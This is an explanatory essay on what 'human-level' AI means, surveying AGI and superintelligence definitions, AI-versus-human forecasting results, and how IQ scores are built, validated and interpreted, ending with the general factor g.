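# Human Cognitive Limits as a Yardstick for Machine Intelligence: IQ, Fatigue, Emotion and the Idea of a Human Ceiling

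## What "human level" means

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), "human level" is the point at which a machine does mental work as well as people do. The phrase usually evokes a line with insects and mice near the low end, chimpanzees further up and humans further still. Machines move up the line towards the human mark and perhaps past it. This picture assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that every animal, person and machine has some amount of, and that people are close enough together on the line to share a mark.

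One version of the human-level line has a mathematical definition. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the Legg-Hutter score, a hypothetical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Each agent gets a single number, so any two can be ranked. They use the score as a guide to thinking and accept that a real system may be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Whether that unevenness makes any single ranking of minds arbitrary is a separate dispute.

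### Four separate claims

Discussions of human-level machine intelligence often combine four claims: that human cognition has limits, that machines lack those limits, that people and machines can be placed on one scale, and that machines will either stop at the human point on that scale or pass it. Each claim can be true while the others are false. A common argument treats them as one, reasoning that computers will overtake brains because brains are slow and get tired, while computers are fast and do not. That reasoning does not by itself establish its conclusion.

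Human limits are a matter for psychology and physiology. A person can keep only a few unfamiliar items in mind at once, and this would be true even if computers didn't exist or had the same limit. A program that copied a brain cell by cell and ran at the brain's pace, for example, might forget and tire as the original did.

Whether a machine has limits such as fatigue depends on its hardware and software, not on how people perform. A pocket calculator never tires or drops a digit, yet nobody considers its general ability close to human level. Genewein and colleagues list advantages that digital systems gain with more computing power, including faster processing, larger working memory and exact copies of a trained system. They also note that analog computation may in principle use less energy, and that physics and computational complexity theory limit every system, however intelligent.

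Chess rates people and programs on a common scale, the Elo rating, which is based on wins and losses. The scale has kept working as programs went from losing to club players to beating world champions. It measures playing strength, but it doesn't explain why one player is stronger than another or predict how far programs will improve.

A prediction that machines will stop at human level, or pass it, can come true without a common scale. A machine that did every task better than every person would have passed people however the tasks were weighted. A machine could also pass people while sharing some of their limits, just as a company can outperform any one of its employees although all of them sleep. Conversely, a tireless machine with an enormous memory could still stall near human performance if it could learn only what people already know. Genewein and colleagues think a halt near human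 intelligence is unlikely, at least for collectives of AI systems, because of the advantages of digital systems. They expect diminishing returns or hard limits in computing power to determine where progress ends.

### The machines in question

Most of the AI systems now compared with humans are language models, which learn to predict text and usually receive further training that rewards good answers. A language model works from a stretch of text called its context, which holds the user's request, any documents and the model's own work so far. The context serves as short-term memory, and engineers measure its length in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a context of 1,000,000 tokens, enough for several novels, for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026.

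Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Anthropic reports that its model Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, when it could use software tools. Success in practical work is harder to attribute to skill at taking tests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a security model from OpenAI, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing.

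The same generation of models also fails at tasks most office workers can do. The blogger TheZvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme trouble working out what the user wanted. Researchers call this pattern a jagged profile.

### AGI and superintelligence

A machine at human level is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper and that the AI researcher Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes "human-level" systems, which think as well as we do by whatever means, from "human-like" systems, which think by processes comparable to ours.

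Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system with median human ability on most cognitive tasks. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, does not qualify as ASI because it does only one thing.

They also define the group of experts as tens of thousands of well-coordinated people who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them in a tenth of the time or less. They limit the technology because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without that limit, a group of people could match any superintelligence by first building one and then giving it the problem.

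Other definitions compare machines with different groups of people. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, refers only to "humans", and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that definitions of this kind could mean the best human at a task, a random one or an average one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects targets ranging from the typical worker to the best professionals. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the well-educated individual, and *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform.

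| Term and source | Whom the system has to equal or beat | On which tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | "humans", not further specified | most economically valuable work |
| High-level machine intelligence (expert surveys) | a typical human | most professions |
| AGI (*A Definition of AGI*) | a well-educated individual | core cognitive abilities, without physical skills |
| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | the median human | most cognitive tasks |
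| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | the median adult among those who have the skill | most cognitive tasks |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*) | the best human professionals | virtually all cognitive tasks |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | large, well-coordinated groups of experts | virtually all tasks |

Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with Competent AGI, but the two definitions can set very different standards. Morris and colleagues would compare a machine's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Most adults cannot read Latin at all, so a machine that reads it badly already beats the median adult but may still be well below the median Latinist.

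At the top end, "human level" means equaling the best professional in every field at once, which no person can do. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* notes that AGI is often used in this demanding sense, to mean something like a large collection of top experts combined. Genewein and colleagues would already count a system at expert level in every field as a form of superintelligence, though it would fall below their threshold for ASI.

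In the scheme of Morris and colleagues, the levels above Competent are Expert, which requires reaching the 90th percentile of skilled adults, Exceptional, which requires the 99th, and Superhuman, which requires outperforming every human. A percentile gives the share of people a score beats but not the margin, which statisticians measure in standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how widely scores spread around their mean, and is the square root of the average squared distance from it. If half of a group scores 40 and the other half 60, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. Where scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about 68 per cent of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95 per cent within two. On that curve, the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean and the 99th is 2.33.

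*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects defining general intelligence by comparison with humans. It argues that people differ too much in culture, schooling and tools for "human" to be a definite reference, and that human competence is itself an adaptation to a narrow range of tasks, so a machine that equaled people would not thereby be general. This is a good objection to "human level" as a definition of general intelligence, but it does not apply to comparing a machine with a specified group of people on specified tasks.

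Two proposals replace the single human mark with a distribution of people. Burnell and colleagues would test a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report what share of them a system outperforms in each of ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose the world population as the reference. If a fraction p of all people would solve a task, its difficulty level is −log_B(p), where B sets the size of a step. With B = 10, a task that one person in ten solves has level 1, and a task that one in a hundred solves has level 2. They use a language model to extrapolate from the people who took the test to the whole world, so the scale's accuracy depends on the model's estimates.

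A shared scale of difficulty is useful only if tasks that are hard for people tend to be hard for machines too. Correlation measures this tendency as a number between −1 and +1. It is +1 when two sets of scores rise together perfectly, 0 when they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. The standard version, Pearson's, uses the sizes of the scores, while Spearman's uses only their order. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that human and machine errors correlate, given a good measure of difficulty.

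The choice of human reference can have financial consequences. When Microsoft and OpenAI revised their partnership in October 2025, they agreed that an expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, shows how such a panel might split. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. He did the scoring alone, but it doesn't affect his diagnosis that a phrase like "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort each side has.

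### One task, several verdicts

Forecasting makes the effect of the reference easy to see, because amateurs, experts, teams, markets and machines have all been tested on the same kind of question. Forecasters give the probability of an event, and their accuracy is often measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

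Language models passed the level of ordinary people at forecasting some time ago. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the Forecasting Research Institute's update on its benchmark ForecastBench, reports that the public's median forecast fell from second place to 22nd within a year. Superforecasters, the people with the best records, still did better than the best model in the sample, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 (lower is better).

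By July 2026, how AI compared with experts had also changed. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. Superforecasters last supplied predictions in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result on the grounds that some of the questions require little more than a sports database or climate records, unlike the novel geopolitical problems that clients bring. Good Judgment supplies human forecasts to such clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but readers can check its point about the questions.

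The evidence is mixed on whether AI can forecast better than the best individual human. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the best human came third. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes another contest that summer, in which four of ten professional forecasters finished above every individual bot. The two contests had different entrants, and luck plays a considerable part in a single season's results.

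Wilson also compared the ten professionals as a team with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94 times in 100. A team of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind, so the result depends on the choice of machines too. The superforecaster median is also a group benchmark. A commenter on a forum copy of the earlier Forecasting Research Institute update pointed out that a crowd's median usually beats any single member, which makes it unfair to compare one model with that median.

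The hardest reference to beat so far is the market price, which pools the judgement of many traders. ForecastBench gives entrants that price along with the question. It had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of them, including the leading AI system and the superforecaster median, had reliably beaten the price.

All these verdicts concern questions about whether something will happen. Many decisions depend instead on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The experts consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* say that AI forecasters still trail the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

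## How an IQ score is made and what it measures

The intelligence quotient, or IQ, is the best-known attempt to express a person's mental ability as a number. An IQ score shows how far a person's test result lies above or below the average for people of the same age.

### From mental age to the modern score

In 1904 the French Ministry of Education set up a commission to decide whether children with learning difficulties should go to a special school attached to an asylum. Alfred Binet, a psychologist who took part in the commission, and the psychiatrist Théodore Simon thought these children were slow rather than sick. In 1905 Binet and Simon published a test to identify such children. A child who passed the tasks that eight-year-olds usually pass, and nothing harder, had a mental age of eight.

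In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age, because a mental age of eight is impressive in a six-year-old but worrying in a twelve-year-old. Multiplying the result by 100 gives the six-year-old an IQ of 133 and the twelve-year-old an IQ of 67.

Stern's quotient doesn't work for adults, because test performance stops rising steadily with age. A 40-year-old who did exactly as well as a typical 20-year-old would get an IQ of 50. David Wechsler, an American psychologist, dropped the division in the test he published in 1939 and compared people with others of their own age instead. The name survived, although modern IQ is no longer a quotient:

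IQ = 100 + 15z

Here z is the number of standard deviations between a person's result and the average for their age. Someone 1.5 standard deviations above the mean has an IQ of 100 + 15 × 1.5 = 122.5. About 1 person in 15 scores at least that high. Someone one standard deviation below the mean has an IQ of 85.

In practice, test publishers obtain z from a person's rank. They first give the test to a norm sample, a group that resembles the population in age, sex, education and other respects. The current adult test, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, Fifth Edition (WAIS-5), used a sample of 2,020 people aged 16 to 90 (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024, *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*). Each age band up to 69 had 180 people, and each older band had 100. Someone who scores higher than 84 per cent of their age band gets an IQ of 115, because 84 per cent of a normal curve lies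 below z = 1. This scoring method gives IQ scores their bell shape, even if the raw scores are distributed differently.

The Full Scale IQ on the WAIS-5 combines scores from seven subtests, including defining words, copying patterns with blocks and completing visual sequences. Combining such different tasks makes some sense because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others, a pattern that underlies the idea of a general factor. The psychologist converts each raw score to a scaled score, which has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 within the age group, then adds the scaled scores and uses a table to convert the sum to an IQ. In Pearson's sample *WISC-V Score Report* (2013), for the children's version of the test, a child's scaled scores add up to 67, just under the average of 70. A sum of 67 converts to a Full Scale IQ of 97, at the 42nd percentile.

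The same raw score can convert to very different scaled scores at different ages. In the tables for the children's test in *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019), a raw Vocabulary score of 42 gives a scaled score of 24 to a child who has just turned six and 18 to one who has just turned ten.

### Why very high scores mean little

On a normal curve, scores become rare very quickly as they move away from the mean.

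| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above this score | Number expected in a norm sample of 2,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 | 349 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 50 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 | 3 |
| 150 | 3.33 | 1 in 2,330 | 1 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 0.07 |
| 180 | 5.33 | 1 in 20 million | 0.0001 |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion | 0.00000003 |

The score in the last row is rarer than one in 8 billion, which is about the whole human population. Data are scarce even at much lower scores. The norm sample for the children's test had 2,200 members, and Raiford and colleagues report that only 16 of them reached 150 on any composite score. Every child gets several composites (for verbal comprehension, working memory and so on), so a Full Scale IQ of 150 was probably rarer still. The test also covers ages 6 to 16, which leaves about 200 children for each year of age. The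 publisher therefore has to extrapolate to decide what raw score a seven-year-old needs for an IQ of 160.

Raiford and colleagues extended the scale to a maximum of 210 after the National Association for Gifted Children asked for a way to tell highly gifted children apart. They used the original norm sample and 108 highly gifted children. The highest Full Scale IQ in the gifted group was 162 on the new norms, and the group's average rose only from 134.9 to 136.3. The upper rows of the tables are based on the shape of the normal curve rather than on children who scored that high. On that curve, about 1 person in 9 trillion would have an IQ of 210.

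Biographies of child prodigies sometimes mention IQs near 200. Many of these figures come from the old quotient, which divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100, so a four-year-old who performed like a typical eight-year-old scored 200. Such children are unusual, but they are far more common than 1 in 76 billion, the expected frequency of scores of 200 or above on the modern scale, where the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 15.

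### No zero and no "twice as intelligent"

An IQ of zero would be a score 6.67 standard deviations below the mean, not an absence of intelligence. For this reason, a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. If Wechsler had set the mean at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, the same two people would have scored 767 and 300, and the first would have seemed more than two and a half times as intelligent.

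Equal differences in IQ don't necessarily reflect equal differences in ability. An essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus compares IQ with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by their ability to scratch one another. Topaz, corundum and diamond are each one step apart on that scale, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum. Similarly, the gap between IQs of 100 and 115 equals the gap between 130 and 145 in standard deviations, but nobody has shown that the two gaps represent equal differences in intelligence.

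People sometimes describe a future superintelligence as "an AI with an IQ of 1,000". By the formula, that is a result 60 standard deviations above the human mean. The normal curve puts fewer than one person in 10^783 that high, so no norm sample could ever establish what test performance would earn the score. Nor could the test itself register it. The Vocabulary subtest for children ends at 54 raw points, and two machines that both earned all 54 would get the same result even if one was far more capable. Going back to Stern's quotient doesn't help, since it would require a 30-year-old with a mental age of 300. The phrase has no defined meaning beyond "very intelligent". (The IQ scores that people report for existing AI systems come from human test questions and raise separate problems.)

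### How repeatable the scores are

Within the ordinary range, IQ tests are among the most consistent instruments in psychology. Winter and colleagues report a reliability of 0.97 for the WAIS-5, so about 97 per cent of the variation in scores reflects stable differences between people and the rest is measurement error. The typical error in one person's score is 15 × √(1 − 0.97), or about 2.6 points. In Pearson's sample report, a child's IQ score of 97 has a typical error of 3 points and a 95 per cent interval from 91 to 103.

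When 201 people took the WAIS-5 twice, about a month apart, their two scores correlated at 0.93. They kept nearly the same order, but the correlation would be just as high if everyone had gained ten points. People do tend to gain on a second sitting, typically four or five points, because they know what sort of question to expect. The gain is weak evidence that they would think better outside the test. Researchers who compare two tests therefore have half the participants take one test first and half take the other first.

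A person's IQ score can vary more between different tests than between repeats of the same test. In one study of pupils who took three different IQ tests, one child scored 125, 110 and 105, and another scored 90, 95 and 111, so the first child was ahead on two tests and behind on the third.

### What IQ predicts

Binet and Simon built their test to predict school results, and IQ tests still predict these best. IQ correlates with school grades at about 0.5, and the correlation is higher when researchers combine many exams and reduce measurement error. Deary, Strand and colleagues (2007), in *Intelligence and educational achievement*, followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between general ability at 11 and overall exam performance at 16. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, list longevity, health and job performance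 among the other things that test scores predict.

Researchers dispute how strongly IQ scores correlate with job performance. For two decades the standard figure was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. The underlying studies covered the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test that the US Employment Service used. The average correlation observed in those studies was 0.28, and two corrections raised it to 0.51.

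The first correction allows for error in the measure of performance, which was usually a supervisor's rating. Two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and this noise lowers the measured correlation. With a reliability of 0.60 for the ratings, the corrected correlation is 0.28 / √0.60 = 0.36.

The second allows for range restriction. If a firm hires only people with high scores, its employees will all have similar scores, and those scores will correlate less strongly with job performance than they would among all the applicants. Hunter estimated that scores varied about 1.5 times as widely among applicants as among employees. Adjusting for this raised the correlation by 42 per cent, from 0.36 to 0.51.

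*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) rejected the second correction. The studies had tested people whose employers never saw the scores, so the test could not have narrowed the range directly. Employers could have narrowed it indirectly by hiring on some other basis that correlated with test scores, but a correction factor of 1.5 would require a correlation of at least 0.80. The highest correlations Sackett and colleagues could find between hiring methods were around 0.50, and at that level range restriction usually changes the result by less than 10 per cent. They kept the first correction, added newer and European data, and arrived at 0.31.

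*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an observed correlation of 0.16 between the two, lower again than earlier figures. The correlation rises to 0.22 after correction for noisy ratings and, in the studies that followed applicants over time, for range restriction.

These correlations can be used to compare two randomly chosen workers. If test scores and performance both follow the normal curve, the worker with the higher score is also the better performer 67 per cent of the time at a correlation of 0.51, 60 per cent at 0.31 and 57 per cent at 0.22. Chance alone would give 50 per cent.

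Several specialists reject the lower estimates. According to *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, Ones and Viswesvaran dispute the premise that a correction factor from studies of applicants cannot be applied to studies of current employees. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability’s demise are the next red herring*, argue that a low value leads to paradoxes and that evidence from measures other than ratings also counts. Other critics note that range restriction has several sources. For instance, poor performers may leave or lose their jobs, which narrows the range of both performance and scores. Leaving all of this uncorrected would make the estimate too low.

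The last point is fair, and it makes 0.31 more a cautious estimate than a final value. But it doesn't justify 0.51, which depends on assuming a specific amount of range restriction that nobody measured in those studies. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, a 2015 critique, had already noted that few of the original studies reported the figures needed for the correction. *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) traces part of the inflation to a different shortcut, using national norms instead of the spread of scores among recent local applicants.

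### What the tests leave out

In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this as a narrow starting point for research, and the definition leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

Keith Stanovich, a Canadian psychologist, accepts that IQ predicts some kinds of achievement but argues that it doesn't measure rational thinking, the ability to fit beliefs to evidence and actions to goals. In one of his experiments with Richard West, American students were more willing to ban a dangerous German car from American roads than to let Germany ban an equally dangerous American car. Students with high test scores favoured their own side about as much as other students did. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later built a long test of rational thinking, with topics including probability, scientific reasoning and overconfidence.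 Total scores on it correlate with cognitive ability at about 0.7, so critics doubt that it measures something separate. Even with that overlap, particular biases, such as the one about the cars, could be almost unrelated to IQ.

Creativity is hard to measure with a test where each question has one right answer. Psychologists usually measure it with open-ended tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a brick, and the results correlate only weakly with IQ. These tasks may themselves be poor measures of creativity, since listing uses for a brick is very different from composing a symphony.

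The psychologist Robert Sternberg has long argued that practical skill is another kind of intelligence. Hiring research gives him some support. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compiles correlations with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.40 for job knowledge tests, 0.33 for work samples and 0.31 for general cognitive tests. However, these measures are not independent of IQ. Cognitive tests correlate with job knowledge at 0.48, probably in part because people who do well on them learn a job faster. Employers also cannot use job knowledge tests on applicants who have not yet learned the job.

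Motivation affects test scores, and a bored or anxious person may do worse than they could. It also matters over a working life. Conscientiousness, the personality trait of being organised and persistent, has a correlation of 0.21 with job performance in the same figures, and personality traits are nearly unrelated to cognitive ability.

A single total also doesn't show how much one person's abilities differ from each other. The child with an IQ of 97 in the sample report scored 111 on visual-spatial tasks and 82 on working memory. The 108 gifted children averaged 144 on verbal comprehension and 113 on processing speed, although children with strong verbal ability may have been more likely to be identified as gifted.

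### The charge of cultural bias

The accusation that IQ tests favour some cultures is about as old as mass testing. During the First World War the US Army tested 1.75 million men, and some of the questions were about American life, which a recent immigrant had little chance of answering. Supporters of eugenics used test results to argue for immigration limits and for the forced sterilisation of people they called feeble-minded, and American states went on to sterilise more than 60,000 people.

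Modern test publishers check each question for bias by comparing people from different groups who do equally well on the rest of the test. If one group still does worse on a question, that question probably depends on something other than the ability being tested, and publishers usually remove it. The test as a whole must also have measurement invariance, meaning that it measures the same thing in the same way in each group. Without it, a difference in scores may not reflect a difference in ability.

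Defenders of the tests add that scores generally predict grades and job ratings in the United States about as well for one ethnic group as for another. But researchers found in 2005 that an earlier Wechsler adult test predicted less well for Mexican American students than for white students, and others have questioned the fairness of IQ tests in South Africa.

These checks address a narrower question than many critics have in mind. Sackett and colleagues report that the average scores of white and Black Americans differ by 0.79 standard deviations on cognitive tests used in hiring, compared with 0.23 in structured interviews. Such a gap does not prove that the questions are biased, since unequal schooling, health and wealth can produce real differences in the skills being tested. For the same reason, the gap would not have to be innate even if the questions were fair.

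### The Flynn effect

Publishers periodically test a new norm sample and reset the average score to 100. When they compared new samples with old norms, they found that each generation had answered more questions correctly than the one before. This trend is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. The Danish study *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites two large meta-analyses that put the gain at about three IQ points a decade over the past century. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* puts the worldwide gain from 1909 to 2013 at about 30 points. Scores for reasoning about unfamiliar problems rose by about 35 points and scores for learned knowledge by about 25.

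Taken literally, the total means that an average person of 1909 would score about 70 on the norms of 2013, near the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Half the adults of 1909 plainly did not have an intellectual disability, so the gain cannot be an increase in everything that "intelligence" covers. Some of the gain may reflect familiarity with tests and abstract classification. Better nutrition, medical care and schooling are the usual explanations for the rest, and *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* suggests that their benefits may now be running out.

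In several rich countries, scores have stopped rising or started to fall. A review cited in the Danish study found declines in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. In Norway, scores on military tests fell for men born after 1975, and both the earlier rise and the later fall appear to have environmental rather than genetic causes. In the United States, Winter and colleagues compared results from 186 people who took both the WAIS-5 and its predecessor, whose norms date from 2007 and 2008. They found a gain of 1.2 points a decade instead of the expected three. A second comparison, with 98 sixteen-year-olds, gave the same figure. Both samples are small, and the pandemic occurred between the old norms and the new ones.

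The rate used to correct an IQ score for old norms can decide whether a prisoner is executed. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that states may not execute people with an intellectual disability, for which an IQ of about 70 is a common cut-off. Current guidelines call for subtracting 0.3 points for every year since the publisher collected the norms. A defendant who scores 74 on norms that are 15 years old would have a corrected score of 69.5 at that rate, but 72.2 at the newer rate of 1.2 points a decade.

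Because of the Flynn effect, any comparison between machine and human IQ needs to specify the year of the human norms. Suppose a machine's raw score stays fixed at that of the average American adult in 1950. Its IQ would be 100 on the 1950 norms but 85 on the 2000 norms, assuming human scores rise by three points a decade. The average human IQ doesn't show this rise because each new set of norms resets it to 100.

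The human scores used as a reference also change at different rates. Winter and colleagues describe a study of more than 10,000 American adolescents in which scores on a reasoning test rose by 3.5 points a decade for those with IQs above 130 and fell by 4.9 for those below 70. Different abilities can also move in opposite directions. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* examined a small and highly selected group, Austrian Air Force pilots and air traffic controllers, between 1992 and 2016. Their verbal fluency improved by about a third of an IQ point a year, while their verbal analogy scores declined at almost the same rate.

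## Why scores on different tests rise together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Someone with a large vocabulary is likely to be better than average at mentally rotating shapes and at repeating lists of digits. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between different mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. They have found it in many cultures and in dogs, deer and orangutans, but they still disagree about its cause.

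### Spearman's discovery

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared how clever schoolchildren seemed with how finely they could tell apart pitches, shades and weights. Three people rated the children's intelligence, and pairing each person's ratings with each sense gave nine correlations. If the senses had nothing to do with intelligence, about half should have been negative. All nine were positive, with an average of 0.38 and a minimum of 0.25.

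Measurement error had probably lowered these correlations. Spearman introduced a correction for it, which raised the average to 0.60. A second method gave 0.54, and he adopted the lower value. But he had measured each sense only once and had to guess how large the errors were, so his uncorrected correlations are sounder than the corrected ones.

Spearman took a correlation to mean that two things have something in common, though they could be connected in very different ways. Two people's fortunes rise and fall together if both own shares in the same company, while the weather supposedly varies with sunspots through a more complicated interaction of forces. He left the psychological nature of the common element in intelligence for later work. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, he thought of it as "mental energy". Psychologists now call it the general factor, or g.

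### How to extract a general factor

Suppose a group of people take k tests. Put every test on a scale where its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is 1, so that the total variance is k. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person. (The squared weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would always give more variance.) If every pair of tests correlates at r, there is no reason to give one test more weight than another, so every weight is 1/√k. The variance of the weighted sum is then

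(1/k) × [k + k(k − 1)r] = 1 + (k − 1)r

The first k in the square brackets comes from the variances of the individual tests, and the rest comes from the correlations between them. Dividing by the total variance gives the first component's share:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5, or 60 per cent, of the total variance in scores. The other four components account for 10 per cent each. If the five tests were unrelated, each component would still account for 20 per cent, so interpreting a component's share requires knowing the number of tests.

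In real data the correlations differ from pair to pair, and the computer gives more weight to tests that correlate strongly with the rest. Whenever all the correlations are positive, all the weights in the first component are positive too. A positive manifold therefore always produces a general component, so finding one is no extra evidence for a general ability. The component's size is informative because it shows how strongly the tests correlate.

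Factor analysis, which grew out of Spearman's work, separates what a test shares with other tests from what is specific to it. It treats each score as the general factor multiplied by a number called the loading, plus a remainder specific to the test. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. In the example with five tests, every loading is √0.5, or about 0.71, and the general factor accounts for 50 per cent of the variance. The first principal component accounted for 60 per cent in the same data because it also includes some of the variance that the tests don't share. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent.

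### The hierarchy of abilities

A single factor rarely fits human scores well. Two vocabulary tests correlate with each other more than either does with a test of mental rotation, so verbal tests must share something that the other tests lack. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in the 1930s that such clusters, which he called primary mental abilities, were more informative than g.

John Carroll, another American psychologist, reanalysed more than 460 data sets and in 1993 arranged the results in three levels. Narrow skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, are at the bottom. Skills that correlate especially strongly form broad abilities in the middle. The broad abilities also correlate, and a second round of factor analysis on those correlations produces g at the top. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines this scheme with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John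 Horn, who had distinguished reasoning about new problems from acquired knowledge. The current version has about 16 broad abilities. Ilić and Gignac describe seven that researchers study most often:

| Broad ability | What it covers | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | completing a pattern of shapes |
| Comprehension-knowledge | understanding and using what a culture considers worth knowing | defining words |
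| Short-term memory | holding information for up to about a minute | repeating a list of digits |
| Visual processing | perceiving and manipulating images | recognising a rotated object |
| Quantitative knowledge | mathematical symbols and procedures | arithmetic |
| Processing speed | doing simple tasks quickly | telling two briefly shown figures apart |
| Reading and writing | understanding and producing text | answering questions on a passage |

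*Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports wide agreement that abilities form a hierarchy with g, the general factor, at the top. Horn was an exception who accepted the broad abilities below g but thought that g itself had no psychological meaning.

### One cause or many

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes two meanings of g. Psychometric g is a statistical summary of test scores, while psychological g is a single mental capacity that causes the scores to correlate. The summary can be computed whenever scores on different tests all correlate positively (the positive manifold), so the dispute is about whether the capacity exists.

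The simplest account is that the capacity is real. Each person has a certain amount of it, every test draws on it to some degree, and people who have more of it do better on every test. Candidates for what it is include Spearman's mental energy, the speed or efficiency of neurons, and a network that links the front of the brain with the parietal lobes. This account predicts that the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, which measure how strongly each test draws on the capacity. A test that correlates with arithmetic twice as strongly as a drawing test does should therefore also correlate twice as strongly with every other test. Spearman thought he had found this pattern. Krakauer cites further support from a 2004 study, in which the general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95.

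The psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised in 1914 that scores on different tests could rise together without a general ability, as Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) recount in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. Thomson imagined a mind made of many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, so that a person strong in one is no more likely than anyone else to be strong in another. Each test uses a random selection of elements, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those elements.

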